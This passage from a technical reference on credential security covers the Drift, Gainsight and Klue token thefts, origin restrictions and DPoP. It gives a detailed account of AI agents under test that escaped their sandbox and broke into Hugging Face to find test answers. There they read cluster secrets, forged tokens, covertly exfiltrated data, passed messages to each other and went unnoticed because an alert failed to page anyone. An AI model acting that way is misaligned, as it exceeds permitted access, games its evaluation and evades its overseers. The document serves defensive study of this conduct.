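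A limit on how many records the account could read would have helped more. Cloudflare believes the thief looked up the API limits to stay under them and avoid detection, and those limits evidently allowed the whole export in one job. Suppose Cloudflare had 100,000 cases and Drift's account could read only 500 a day (both figures are invented). In the eight days between first access and revocation, the thief could have taken 4,000 cases, or 4%. The limit would hardly have affected the chatbot if it normally looked up a few dozen records a day.

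### Passwords in the support tickets

Customers had pasted logs, keys and passwords into their Cloudflare support cases, although Cloudflare never asked for these. After the theft, Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with any of them.

The true number of exposed secrets may be higher, because Cloudflare built its scanning tools to find credentials it had issued, and a customer could also have pasted in a password for another company's service. Cloudflare therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised.

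A chatbot's token can endanger companies that have never used the chatbot. The thief used a Drift token to open Cloudflare's Salesforce records, which held a customer's Cloudflare token, and that token might have let the thief change how the customer's website worked. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of the whole campaign was to collect credentials. The thief was already testing some of them by 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce instance. Cloudflare logged an attempt that day to check whether one customer's API token worked, which it did not. Cloudflare does not know where that token came from but suggests it may have come from another Drift customer.

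It is unclear how much the thief gained from these secrets. In late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations, but the thefts had ended only days earlier, and an attacker might wait longer before using them.

The damage someone could do with Drift's token therefore depended partly on what customers had typed into support cases. Narrowing Drift's access to those cases would have helped, and so would keeping secrets out of them. Cloudflare wrote its scanner in response to the theft, but a company could run the same kind of scanner on each ticket as it arrives and cancel any pasted token within minutes.

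### The token that failed at Okta

Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift. Okta says in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that it checked its logs after hearing about the theft and found attempts to use a stolen Drift token on one of its Salesforce instances. The attempts failed because the connection came from an address that was not on Okta's list of allowed addresses. Okta later found that the attempts matched the technical traces Google had published.

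Okta, which calls the setup a significant effort, moved all employees onto a VPN with private exit addresses so that both people and programs would reach Salesforce from known addresses. Restricting only Drift would have taken much less work. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) points out that Drift had declared its address ranges before the attack, so customers could have copied them into a rule. Okta wants the same control on all its online software, but many vendors do not offer it.

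This is some of the better evidence for any permission limit. Okta is surely better run than most companies in this respect, but that matters less here than in surveys of zero-trust adopters, because Okta saw a particular stolen token fail for a particular reason. At Cloudflare, a stolen token for the same application worked from outside Drift's published addresses, and the attacker used it to take data.

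The evidence still calls for caution because Okta was reporting on itself, did not publish its logs, and used both articles to promote its own products and an industry standard it backs. However, the control that stopped the thief was a Salesforce feature that Okta doesn't sell. Cloudflare, which lost data, also recommends address restrictions, though it too sells security products. The more serious problem is that companies are more willing to publish good news than bad. An organisation whose address rule failed, perhaps because an administrator misconfigured it, would have little reason to say so.

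Organisations without an address rule did not always lose data. Google considered 700 organisations potentially affected, but the thief may not have exported data from all of them. The thief did not get Elastic's Salesforce records, and Elastic does not explain why. Okta's account shows that an address rule was enough to stop this thief on these attempts. To estimate how often such rules work, Salesforce would have to count how many stolen tokens were tried against one and how many of those got through anyway.

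### How origin restrictions work

An origin restriction adds a second question to the check on the token. With Drift and Salesforce it works roughly like this:

1. Drift publishes the addresses that its servers use.
2. The customer's administrator enters them in the profile of the Salesforce account through which Drift connects.
3. When somebody presents a Drift token, Salesforce checks the token and also compares the sender's address with the list.
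4. If the address is not on the list, Salesforce refuses, even though the token is valid.

The protection is easy to leave off. According to older Salesforce documentation, address restrictions apply only if someone has configured them on the user's profile, and continuous enforcement is a separate setting that is off by default. Some vendors ask customers to relax the restrictions. Conga does so for its electronic signature product, Conga Sign, because Conga's own address is not always the same. It also tells customers to keep refresh tokens valid until revoked, because the connection may otherwise break. An administrator who follows these instructions creates a token that works from anywhere and doesn't expire as long as Conga Sign stays in regular use.

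Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* describes a newer control that the application's vendor configures. Salesforce checks the sender's IP address whenever an application exchanges a refresh token for a new access token. Customers don't each have to write a rule, and a stolen refresh token is useless from an unknown address. A thief with a copied access token can presumably still use it until it expires, because using it doesn't involve an exchange.

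### How sender-constrained tokens work

A sender-constrained token is tied to a private key instead of a place. One way to do this is mutual TLS. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, much as laptops do in BeyondCorp. The issuing server ties the token to that certificate, and the receiving service rejects the token if the connection uses any other certificate.

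Mutual TLS is awkward for applications that run in a web browser. An alternative called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, puts the proof in each request instead of in the connection. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define it in these steps:

1. The client has a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it asks for a token, it attaches a short signed statement called a proof. The proof contains the public key, the time, a unique identifier, and the method and web address of the request.
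3. The authorisation server issues an access token tied to that public key.
4. For every later request the client signs a new proof, which now also includes a hash of the access token (a short fingerprint calculated from it).
5. The receiving service checks that the signature is valid, that the proof is recent and was made for this method and address, that the fingerprint matches the token, and that the key is the one the token is tied to. If any check fails, it refuses.

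A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof, but someone who controls the client can, and may even prepare proofs in advance by writing future times in them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, out of sight of the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, the server can require each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value chosen by the server.

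DPoP proofs also don't cover the request body. For a refund agent, the proof would typically cover the refund service's address but not the amount. Someone able to alter the request in transit could change $40 to $4,000 without invalidating the proof. TLS encryption usually prevents such changes, and Fett and colleagues require it alongside DPoP.

The attacker at Salesloft copied secrets from environment variables. If Drift had used sender-constrained tokens but stored the client's private keys in environment variables too, the attacker would probably have taken both. Keeping the keys in a separate security module would have forced the attacker to operate through Drift's systems, which is slower and gives defenders more chances to notice.

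| What the attacker has | Address restriction | Sender-constrained token |
|---|---|---|
| A copied token | Stops it | Stops it |
| A copied token and its private key | Stops it | Fails |
| A copied token, used from another machine behind an approved address | Fails | Stops it |
| Control of the approved machine | Fails | Fails |
| A hijacked agent | Fails | Fails |
| An employee's approval for the attacker's own application | Stops it if the rule covers that employee's account | Fails |

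The two controls have different gaps, so using both makes sense. The final row describes a mid-2025 campaign in which, Microsoft reports, callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve a malicious application disguised as a Salesforce tool. A sender-constrained token would not have helped, because the tokens were issued to the attackers' own application.

The attacker had already been inside Drift's AWS environment and could plausibly have taken control of the approved machine. Queries sent from Drift's own servers would have come from approved addresses, so Okta's rule would have let them through. Nobody has explained why the attacker did not do this. The access may have been too limited, or working from outside may have been easier and succeeded often enough.

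The published accounts describe how the tokens were stolen from storage and don't describe any manipulation of the chatbot, so the same theft could have happened to an integration without AI. But Drift also accepted messages from anyone who visited a customer's website, which is the usual way to attempt prompt injection. If a visitor had got a chatbot like this to look up other people's support cases, the requests would have come from the expected servers with a valid token. Only a narrower scope or a cap on the number of records would have limited the damage.

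### Gainsight and Klue

Two later thefts followed much the same course. In autumn 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their customer relationships, and used them to access Salesforce data. Okta says more than 200 organisations were affected. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reports no impact, crediting the same controls. Gainsight had also declared its IP address ranges in advance.

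What happened inside Gainsight is less clear. Krempges (2025) reports in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* that Mandiant found no evidence of an active attacker in Gainsight's logs. But Gainsight had earlier told customers that its logs would not be much use for analysing the suspicious activity, so Mandiant's finding does little to rule out an attacker.

The response disrupted Gainsight's customers. Salesforce cut Gainsight's connection and did not approve its return until 10 December, and other companies disconnected Gainsight too. Some customers' restored connections then stopped after 30 days, even when in constant use, until Salesforce agreed to drop that limit in January. Drift's chatbot was offline for 11 days in September. Mass revocation stops legitimate work along with the theft, which may make companies hesitate to order it. An address rule causes little disruption once it is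 in place, and it works without anyone having to decide to intervene.

Klue, which sells information about business competitors, suffered a similar theft in June 2026. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, cites a finding by the security firm Huntress that the attacker got in with a credential Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. The attacker then stole customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and other services, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms.

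Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft had. It removed access to Salesforce on 12 June, the day after the activity began, and revoked all customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. Even so, the attacker took enough data to start sending extortion emails on 16 June.

Salesforce has since tightened its rules for partner applications. QuotaGuard, which sells a service for meeting one of them, lists five controls, including the address check on refresh tokens, replacing those tokens at each use, and expiring them after 30 days without use. The 30-day expiry would have closed forgotten connections, but it would not have stopped the thief at Drift, who began and finished within 11 days. The address check would have made stolen refresh tokens useless from the thief's own machines if Drift had entered its addresses.

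## What stolen credentials could and could not do at Hugging Face

The thief at Drift used one kind of token to read one kind of record at hundreds of companies. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and collected many kinds of credentials. Some gave almost no access, while a few let the agents obtain most of the others.

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with its usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running these models escaped their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their test, and entered the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered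 actions between 9 and 13 July. Redwood Research, which investigated without taking payment from OpenAI, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were involved.

Hugging Face published its technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through that timeline one credential at a time. Delinea sells credential management software, so its facts are more useful here than its recommendations. OpenAI's August report adds findings from the company's own records of the agents, a few of which differ from Hugging Face's account.

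### Credentials on the first machines

The agents' first credentials were 14 Hugging Face user tokens that somebody had published by mistake in a public dataset. One agent found them on 10 July and shared them with the others. The tokens let the agents do what an ordinary user can do, such as upload files. The agents then used uploaded files to get into the machines where Hugging Face processes datasets. Programs there kept their passwords and keys in environment variables, as Drift had.

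One of these was a static password (one with no expiry date) for an internal database behind the dataset service. According to Delinea, the agents logged in with it at 19:59 UTC on 11 July, six minutes after they gained full control of a machine. Hugging Face checked the audit log for the whole intrusion and found that the agents had read from the database but written nothing to it. The company's network records showed no bulk extraction.

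An expiry date on the password would probably not have kept the agents out of this database. OpenAI's records show that they first obtained a machine's environment variables at 04:38 that morning, more than 15 hours before the login. If the password had changed every hour, any copy taken then would have expired by the evening, but by that time the agents controlled the machine and could have read the current one. Narrower permissions on the database account would have limited them more reliably.

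Each machine also had temporary credentials. Hugging Face runs its programs on Kubernetes, software that spreads work across a group of machines called a cluster, and each machine needs some access to the cluster to take part. OpenAI reports that one GPT-5.6 agent obtained a set of these credentials and could read details of the machine they belonged to and the program running on it. Kubernetes blocked the agent's attempts to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets.

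Agents running the research model got much further. The machine's own permissions were fairly narrow, but the agents used them to get the cluster to issue new 24-hour tokens for a storage component. Hugging Face had given that component permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster.

### One object with 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in named objects called secrets, and permission to read a secret covers everything inside it. On 11 July, between 20:23 and 21:32, the agents read the cluster's secrets. One secret held 136 keys for production systems. According to Delinea, Hugging Face traces all later steps of the intrusion to this read.

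Capping the number of actions could not have limited this loss, because one permitted read was enough to cause it. In the worst-case formula from the first section, the count would be 1, and almost all the difficulty would be in estimating the harm per action. A designer who looked only at the permission, "read one object", could easily have missed how much the object contained.

Moving the keys into 136 separate objects would have helped only if different accounts had permission to read different keys. If eight services had each been able to read only their own 17 keys (an invented division), agents that took over one service would have obtained only 17. They would have had to break into the other services to get the rest, and each attempt would have given Hugging Face another chance to notice.

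### The network key

One of the 136 keys let new devices join Hugging Face's private network. The agents started using it at 21:23, while they were still reading secrets, and enrolled devices 181 times during the intrusion. Delinea and another security vendor, AuthMind, also describe 181 enrolments by the agents, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the agents reaching 181 devices that had already enrolled.

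The 181 enrolments were probably less serious than they sound. Hugging Face had marked the key as belonging to its automated build system, so every device that joined with it got the same access. The first enrolment let the agents reach all 22 machines that AuthMind counts as reachable, including some that connected the network to Hugging Face's source code. The next 180 gave the agents more places to work from but no wider permissions. A single-use key would have allowed only one enrolment, but it might not have reduced the damage. Requiring an administrator to approve each new device would have limited the damage more, though it is awkward for a build system that creates and discards machines all day.

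This key also weakened other protections. OpenAI says the agents used the network credentials to get around Hugging Face's network-level controls on its code repositories and take more data. An origin restriction, like the one that stopped the Drift token at Okta, works only if outsiders can't get an approved address. If a stolen key lets an attacker's machine join the approved network, the restriction won't block that machine's requests.

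### One credential for many clusters

Hugging Face used a central service to give staff and software access to its clusters. It chose to have the service connect to many clusters with the same credential, and it put that credential's identity in the group with unrestricted administrator rights on each one. These choices did little harm until somebody stole the credential.

The agents first used this credential at 22:43 on 11 July and had administrator rights on two clusters within one second. No team could respond in that time, so only a narrower permission, set in advance, could have protected the second cluster once the agents had the credential for the first.

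The accounts differ on how far this went. OpenAI's report says the service listed about 54 clusters. It confirms that the agents had administrator-equivalent access on one connected cluster and created a highly privileged program on another. According to Delinea, Hugging Face found the same pattern of access on every cluster that had given the shared credential these rights, and the agents reached most of them. "Reached" may include clusters where the agents only logged in. The broader count matters more for designing permissions, because the credential allowed full control of every cluster that had given it these rights, whether or not the agents used it.

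Separate credentials would also have made the investigation easier. When many clusters share one credential, a log entry naming it doesn't show which cluster's copy the attacker used. OpenAI had similarly given many of its test environments the same credential for a service that supplies software packages. Agents used this credential to leave messages for one another on that service, without exploiting any flaw. After an outage in early July, OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new test environments.

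### The key that signs tokens

The agents also took a signing key, the secret with which an issuer marks its tokens as genuine. Tokens of this kind normally work as follows:

1. The issuer writes a token that names the user, lists the permissions and gives an expiry time.
2. The issuer signs the token with a private key.
3. The receiving service checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that the token has not expired.
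4. If both checks succeed, the service accepts the token without asking the issuer about it.

Anyone with the private key can carry out the first two steps. The thief decides which user to name and when the token expires. A rule that tokens last five minutes is only a minor inconvenience, because the thief can sign a new token when the old one expires. Revoking individual tokens doesn't help, since the issuer has no record of the forged ones. Scope limits also fail if the receiving service relies on the permissions written in the token.

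There was a clear example on OpenAI's own systems a few days later. On 13 July, agents copied the signing key for administrator tokens on OpenAI's package service. On 19 July, agents from a different unreleased model found the key material the earlier agents had left behind, along with code for forging tokens. They signed a new administrator token, and the service accepted it. Six days is the combined lifetime of 1,728 consecutive five-minute tokens. OpenAI observes that the agents did not need to keep any program running on the service in the meantime, because they could make new credentials at any time.

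On 9 July, agents had also obtained tokens for the same service that were valid for a year. These had few permissions, and the agents' later attempts to gain administrator rights failed. So a one-year token did less damage than a key that could have been used to sign one-minute tokens.

How much the agents did with Hugging Face's signing key is less certain. According to Delinea, Hugging Face saw the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI reports that on 12 July an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. OpenAI's account is more likely to be right because it is later and more specific, and because OpenAI had records from the agents' side. Hugging Face may have missed the download because a correctly signed forgery looks the same in a log as a real token.

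The remedy is to replace the signing key. Every service must stop trusting the old public key, which also invalidates every genuine token signed with the old key. Delinea says teams put this off because of the disruption. It recommends keeping the key in a separate signing service, so that other programs can request signatures without holding the key. Delinea sells related products, but the advice is sound because an attacker who takes over one of those programs can then get tokens only while they still have access to it. The signing service can also refuse unusual requests and record the rest.

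The receiving service can also check each token against a list of tokens the issuer created, much as Google's gateways check device certificates against its inventory. The check slows every request and makes the list a target for attackers, so it probably makes most sense for administrator tokens and payments.

The table compares expiry with other limits for the five credentials. The judgments in it are this reference's own.

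| Credential | Effect of a one-hour life | What would probably have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| Database password | Little, because the agents could read the current one | A database account limited to the records the program needs |
| Object with 136 keys | Little, because renewed keys would appear in the same object | Separate read permissions for each service |
| Network key | No new enrolments after an hour, but devices already on the network might stay | Approval of new devices and a smaller reachable network |
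| Shared connector credential | It might have expired before first use, but the agents could have read its replacement | A different credential for each cluster, without full administrator rights |
| Signing key | None, if only the tokens expire | A signing service that never releases the key |

### Requests that the systems refused

Permissions also stopped the agents in several places. Delinea reports that the cloud provider refused every attempt to change cloud resources because the machines' credentials did not allow it. It also counts 84 refused operations on the store of credentials and on the clusters' keys. The agents never reached Hugging Face's main production database. They tried to connect twice and got no answer, because the database was on a private connection and accepted only listed addresses.

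The refused cloud changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, as saying that the agents marked every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. A refusal still suggests that the credential lacked the permission, but the agents were testing what they could do and apparently didn't try to get around the refusals. An attacker who wanted to delete Hugging Face's storage might have looked for another credential with that permission.

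The 84 refusals and the unreachable database are somewhat better evidence, since nothing suggests that the agents were only simulating those requests. Even so, the agents obtained 136 keys from one place while being refused elsewhere. Refusing an operation does little good if another operation returns the same secrets, and the published figures do not show how many of the refused operations could have been bypassed this way.

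The agents had permission to propose source code changes but not to publish them, which is a useful separation for any agent that writes code. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* lists changing code and proposing changes for review among the actions one stolen token permitted. The agents did both in a private repository. OpenAI says they also got the automated build system to run code that contacted an outside address. Delinea lists the attempt to compromise the build system among the things that Hugging Face's policies blocked. Both can be true if the code ran but could not do anything more. Nobody merged or released the proposed change.

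### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Several systems produced signals, and software that uses language models to sort security alerts connected them as signs of an attack. But the software did not page the on-call team. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that the software "failed to correctly raise the alert's criticality". noze blames a failure to connect the signals, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says that connecting them revealed the compromise.

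The agents kept working during the delay, taking 7,677 of their recorded actions, or 44%, on Saturday, 11 July. They had administrator rights on two clusters about two hours and twenty minutes after they started reading secrets. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

Detection was too slow partly because of an ordinary mistake in ranking alerts, and not only because the agents worked at machine speed. If the alert had reached somebody by 20:30 on Saturday, two hours would have been enough to cut off the affected machines before the agents used the connector credential. Faster detection could not have stopped the agents from moving from the first cluster to the second, which took them only a second.

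A simple alarm for unusual activity would also have had trouble detecting the actions that mattered most, which were a small number of successful reads and logins with valid credentials. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and Delinea attributes only 271 of them, about 1.5%, to the three phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems. An alarm might still have caught the failures, since an agent that tries thousands of actions generates a lot of unusual activity before one works.

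OpenAI also had warnings. On 27 June, an alert led its responders to agents misusing the package service during the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI has since deployed monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it says would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved this monitoring with hindsight, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch a different kind of incident.

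Delinea seems broadly right to conclude that detection ended the intrusion and permissions limited the damage in the meantime. It also argues that whether a control held depended on whether somebody had properly scoped it. This is partly circular, because any permission that failed looks badly scoped after an intrusion. Hugging Face had also protected its code repositories with network controls, and the agents got past them with a credential from somewhere else. Still, the permissions that held did not depend on staff being available on a Saturday night. Without detection, though, the agents could have kept looking for gaps for as long as their tests ran.

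### What the agents took

The agents did little harm compared with what the credentials permitted. According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests they were trying to solve. They also read customer records about search queries on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no effect on other public models, datasets or software packages.

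According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private data into public places. In one case, an agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Other agents did much the same with secrets from the clusters so that agents elsewhere could fetch and decrypt them.

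The small harm is weak evidence that Hugging Face had limited its credentials well, because the agents were looking for test answers and used little of what their administrator rights allowed. An organisation that judged its permissions by this outcome would be relying on the next intruder to have similarly limited aims. A criminal group with the same access could have stopped the service and demanded money.

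### Replacing every credential

Hugging Face began revoking credentials before it knew who had attacked it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked for help on 20 July with revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which helped the two companies realise they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's report says only that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.

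Delinea reports that during the clean-up, Hugging Face replaced all the tokens and credentials in its infrastructure, including those on clusters that the agents had never entered. This covered network keys, cloud keys, database passwords and signing keys. Hugging Face also wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters as a precaution, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

Hugging Face had good reason to replace credentials even on untouched clusters. The agents had disguised much of the data they sent out, and a first automated search of the captured traffic found only about a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered by decoding it. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets found in that first search, about three quarters of the known stolen secrets would still have worked. The shared connector credential also made it hard to prove that any particular cluster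 was safe.

Delinea calls this replacement the largest cost of the incident but gives no figures for hours or money. As a hypothetical example, if each of the 136 keys were used by three programs and each program took ten minutes to update, the 408 updates would take 68 hours, not counting repairs to programs that break. Shared credentials add a further difficulty because all their users must switch at nearly the same time. If the old credential keeps working during a gradual switch, the thief keeps access too.

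The order of replacement also matters, because attackers who can still read an organisation's secret store can collect the new secrets too. Defenders therefore have to remove the attackers before replacing the secrets. They also need to replace a stolen signing key early, since a thief could otherwise use it to forge a token that gives access to the new secrets. OpenAI had a related problem after it rebuilt its package service and revoked the agents' credentials in early July. Within days, other agents had found a new way through the same service to the internet.

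### Changes to the permissions

Hugging Face's first disclosure mentions stricter controls on what its clusters will run and a promise that serious alerts will page somebody within minutes on any day of the week. Delinea lists further changes from the timeline:

- Programs can no longer read the cloud credentials of the machine they run on.
- More programs now prove their identity through the platform they run on, in place of a stored password or key.
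- Hugging Face has shut down the connector service and is rebuilding it.
- It committed to stricter rules on where credentials may be used from, and to tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place.

Delinea considers the first of these the most valuable single change, because the machines' credentials let the agents start acting as part of the cluster. It also requires only a configuration change. It would not have protected the database password, which was already in the program's environment.

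OpenAI went further and removed the package service from its test environments. It now blocks high-risk tests from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and is adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

Replacing stored passwords with identities issued by the platform should make the next clean-up much smaller, because there will be fewer long-lived secrets to find and replace. It protects less against agents that have taken over a running program, because the program still needs access to its database and whoever controls the program can read the same data.

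## Credentials issued for one task and kept from the model

The Drift tokens and many of the Hugging Face credentials existed before any task needed them and kept working afterwards. A stricter design gives an agent no standing access. Software issues a credential when a task needs one, limits it to that task, and keeps it where the model cannot read it.

### One refund from start to finish

At a hypothetical online shop, a support employee named Maria asks an agent to refund $40 on order 8841. Two programs stand between the agent and the payment service. A broker decides which credentials to issue, and a proxy adds those credentials to the agent's requests and forwards the requests.

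1. Maria types her request into the support application. Before the agent has read anything, the application gives the broker the order number, the amount and Maria's access token.
2. The model generates a call to the refund tool. The harness passes it to the proxy with no credential attached.
3. The broker checks that Maria may approve refunds, that this agent may act for her, and that the call matches the order and amount she gave.
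4. The broker sends Maria's token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one in exchange.
5. The server returns a token that lasts one minute.
6. The proxy attaches the token, forwards the call to the payment service, and hands back the result without the token.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the exchange in steps 4 and 5. The broker's request must include a subject token, which represents the person the work is for. It can also include an actor token for whoever will do the work, and it can name the target service and the scope. For Maria's refund, the new token might contain these fields:

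| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | shop-login | The server that issued the token |
| sub | maria | The user the agent is working for |
| act | refund-agent | The party now acting for her |
| aud | payments | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | refund:create | The permitted action |
| exp | 14:01:00 | The expiry time, one minute after issue |
| order | 8841 | The only order it covers |
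| max_amount | $40 | The largest permitted refund |

The shop added the last two fields itself. Without them, the token would permit any refund Maria could make during that minute. At one $100 refund a second, that comes to $6,000. A payment service that doesn't recognise the extra fields will probably ignore them, so the proxy should check the order and amount as well.

The "act" field records who did what. If the token named only Maria, the payment service could not tell the agent's refunds from her own. Jones and colleagues call that impersonation. They call it delegation when the token names both Maria and the agent. Delegation gives investigators the information that Microsoft found missing from many logs.

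Token exchange also has risks. A token with two scopes and three target services permits both scopes at all three, so a broker that requests everything in one token can easily grant too much. Cancelling Maria's original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens already obtained with it, which matters much more if they last a day than if they last a minute. The server should make the broker prove its own identity, because otherwise anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

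### Why the model should not hold the key

A simpler system would give the model the password and tell it to be careful. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi et al., 2026) tested how well that works by giving seven models account details for fictional services and sending the models to both genuine and fraudulent login pages. When the user supplied a link and asked the model to log in, the models gave account details to the fraudulent page in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases.

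Models that were only sorting an inbox leaked less but also completed fewer legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of legitimate requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Telling models to release details only to trusted sites helped some and made others much less useful.

The models were especially poor at noticing unencrypted connections. Opus 4.8 leaked in 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address but in 90.6% of cases with the right address and no encryption. Some readers may consider the unencrypted leaks less serious, and they make up roughly a third of Opus's leaks in that test. But a proxy that attaches a password only to encrypted requests for one fixed address would withhold it in both cases, without judging whether a page looks genuine. Newer models may do better, but the proxy's rule doesn't depend on that.

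Credentials also reach models by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent a task, and found credential problems in 520. Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. A programmer prints a key while testing, and the agent's framework then gives the model everything the program prints.

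*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a proxy built for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell settings, and had also found that every program on another agent's machine could read that agent's credential file. In the new design, the proxy runs as a small separate program next to each agent and holds the keys. The agent sends a request to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards the request. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. An attacker who hijacks the agent can use the proxy but cannot read the keys.

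### Testing a vault

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial version of this idea, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. The agent's code names a connector, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the credential to the outgoing request only if the request is going to that connector's own address.

They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, each with a single connector, and wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. The probes looked for the credential in several places:

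- the environment variables and common credential files of the machine running the agent's code
- the request as the agent's code had prepared it
- three outside services that send back whatever they receive, which would have shown the credential if the vault had attached it for the wrong address
- two unrelated services that need a login
- the internal addresses where cloud machines can obtain their own credentials

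An authorised call to GitHub also had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would have passed every other probe. All 16 scored probes gave the expected result, and none found a credential.

The experiment has no comparison without the vault, so it cannot show how much the vault reduces leaks. The rates that Ahmed and colleagues measured cannot serve as that comparison, because the "vault" in their test was a list of passwords shown to the model. Sixteen probes are also very few, and they were not a random sample of possible attacks. Even if they had been, 16 passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17%. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the vault, did not test redirects or a compromised destination. They suggest that the most valuable next step is to run an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault.

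One connector failed because the vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, while the service expects it in the web address. The service rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not do its work, and a hurried administrator might respond to such a failure by pasting the key into the prompt.

### The agent can still ask

An agent that cannot read a key can still use it through the proxy. If a malicious email tricks the refund agent into paying a stranger, the proxy will attach a valid token unless a rule forbids that particular refund. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

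Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, up to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own estimates, but the order seems right, because a vault doesn't limit what the key can do at the outside service.

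Hiding the key from the model still prevents an attacker from copying it and using it from another machine after the task ends, as the thief did with Drift's tokens. Every request also passes through one place that can record, slow or refuse it.

*SUDP* (2026) ties each use of a secret to one approved operation. The user approves the operation with an authenticator, and the same step releases the key material needed to unlock the secret. An agent approved to refund $40 on order 8841 therefore cannot use the secret for anything else. Every use requires its own approval, and *SUDP* lists the overhead of those approvals under realistic workloads as an open question.

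### Tokens that run out of uses

A broker can also limit how often an agent uses a permission. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that issues a signed token for each permitted tool at the start of a session. By default, a token lasts 600 seconds and allows 50 uses. Each successful call consumes one use, and the harness blocks further calls once the token has expired or has no uses left.

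These limits bound the damage but are generous. The test system had 16 tools, so a hijacked agent could make up to 800 calls in ten minutes. The number of uses should depend on what the tool does, because 50 database deletions could destroy a company that could survive 50 bad refunds. If the harness renews the tokens, limiting total use also requires a budget that carries over from one token to the next.

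Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks, with and without five kinds of attack. In the simplest set-up, with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode, SafeHarness cut the share of unsafe runs from 51.2% to 28.7% and the share of successful attacks from 49.2% to 26.4%. The agent still gave a meaningful response in 94% of tasks. In a version with a second agent acting as critic, SafeHarness reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.5% to 77.9%.

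Almost none of this improvement can be confidently credited to the tokens, because SafeHarness also filters incoming text, has another model judge suspicious calls, and restores earlier states after an attack, and the tokens were not tested alone. Agents in the simplest set-up took at most five steps, so they could hardly have reached 50 uses. A safety instruction in the prompt alone achieved nearly half of the total improvement, reducing unsafe runs to 40.7%. All the tools were simulated, and a language model did the grading. The case for use limits therefore rests more on the arithmetic of the worst-case bound than on this experiment.

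### Permission that lapses before the action

Even a correct approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that reads an approval and then prepares a software release. The owner then withdraws the approval, but a check that looks only at the software still passes because the release has not changed, and the service publishes it.

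Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it affects real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. One product let a user approve a script and then ran whatever the file contained later, even if somebody had rewritten it.

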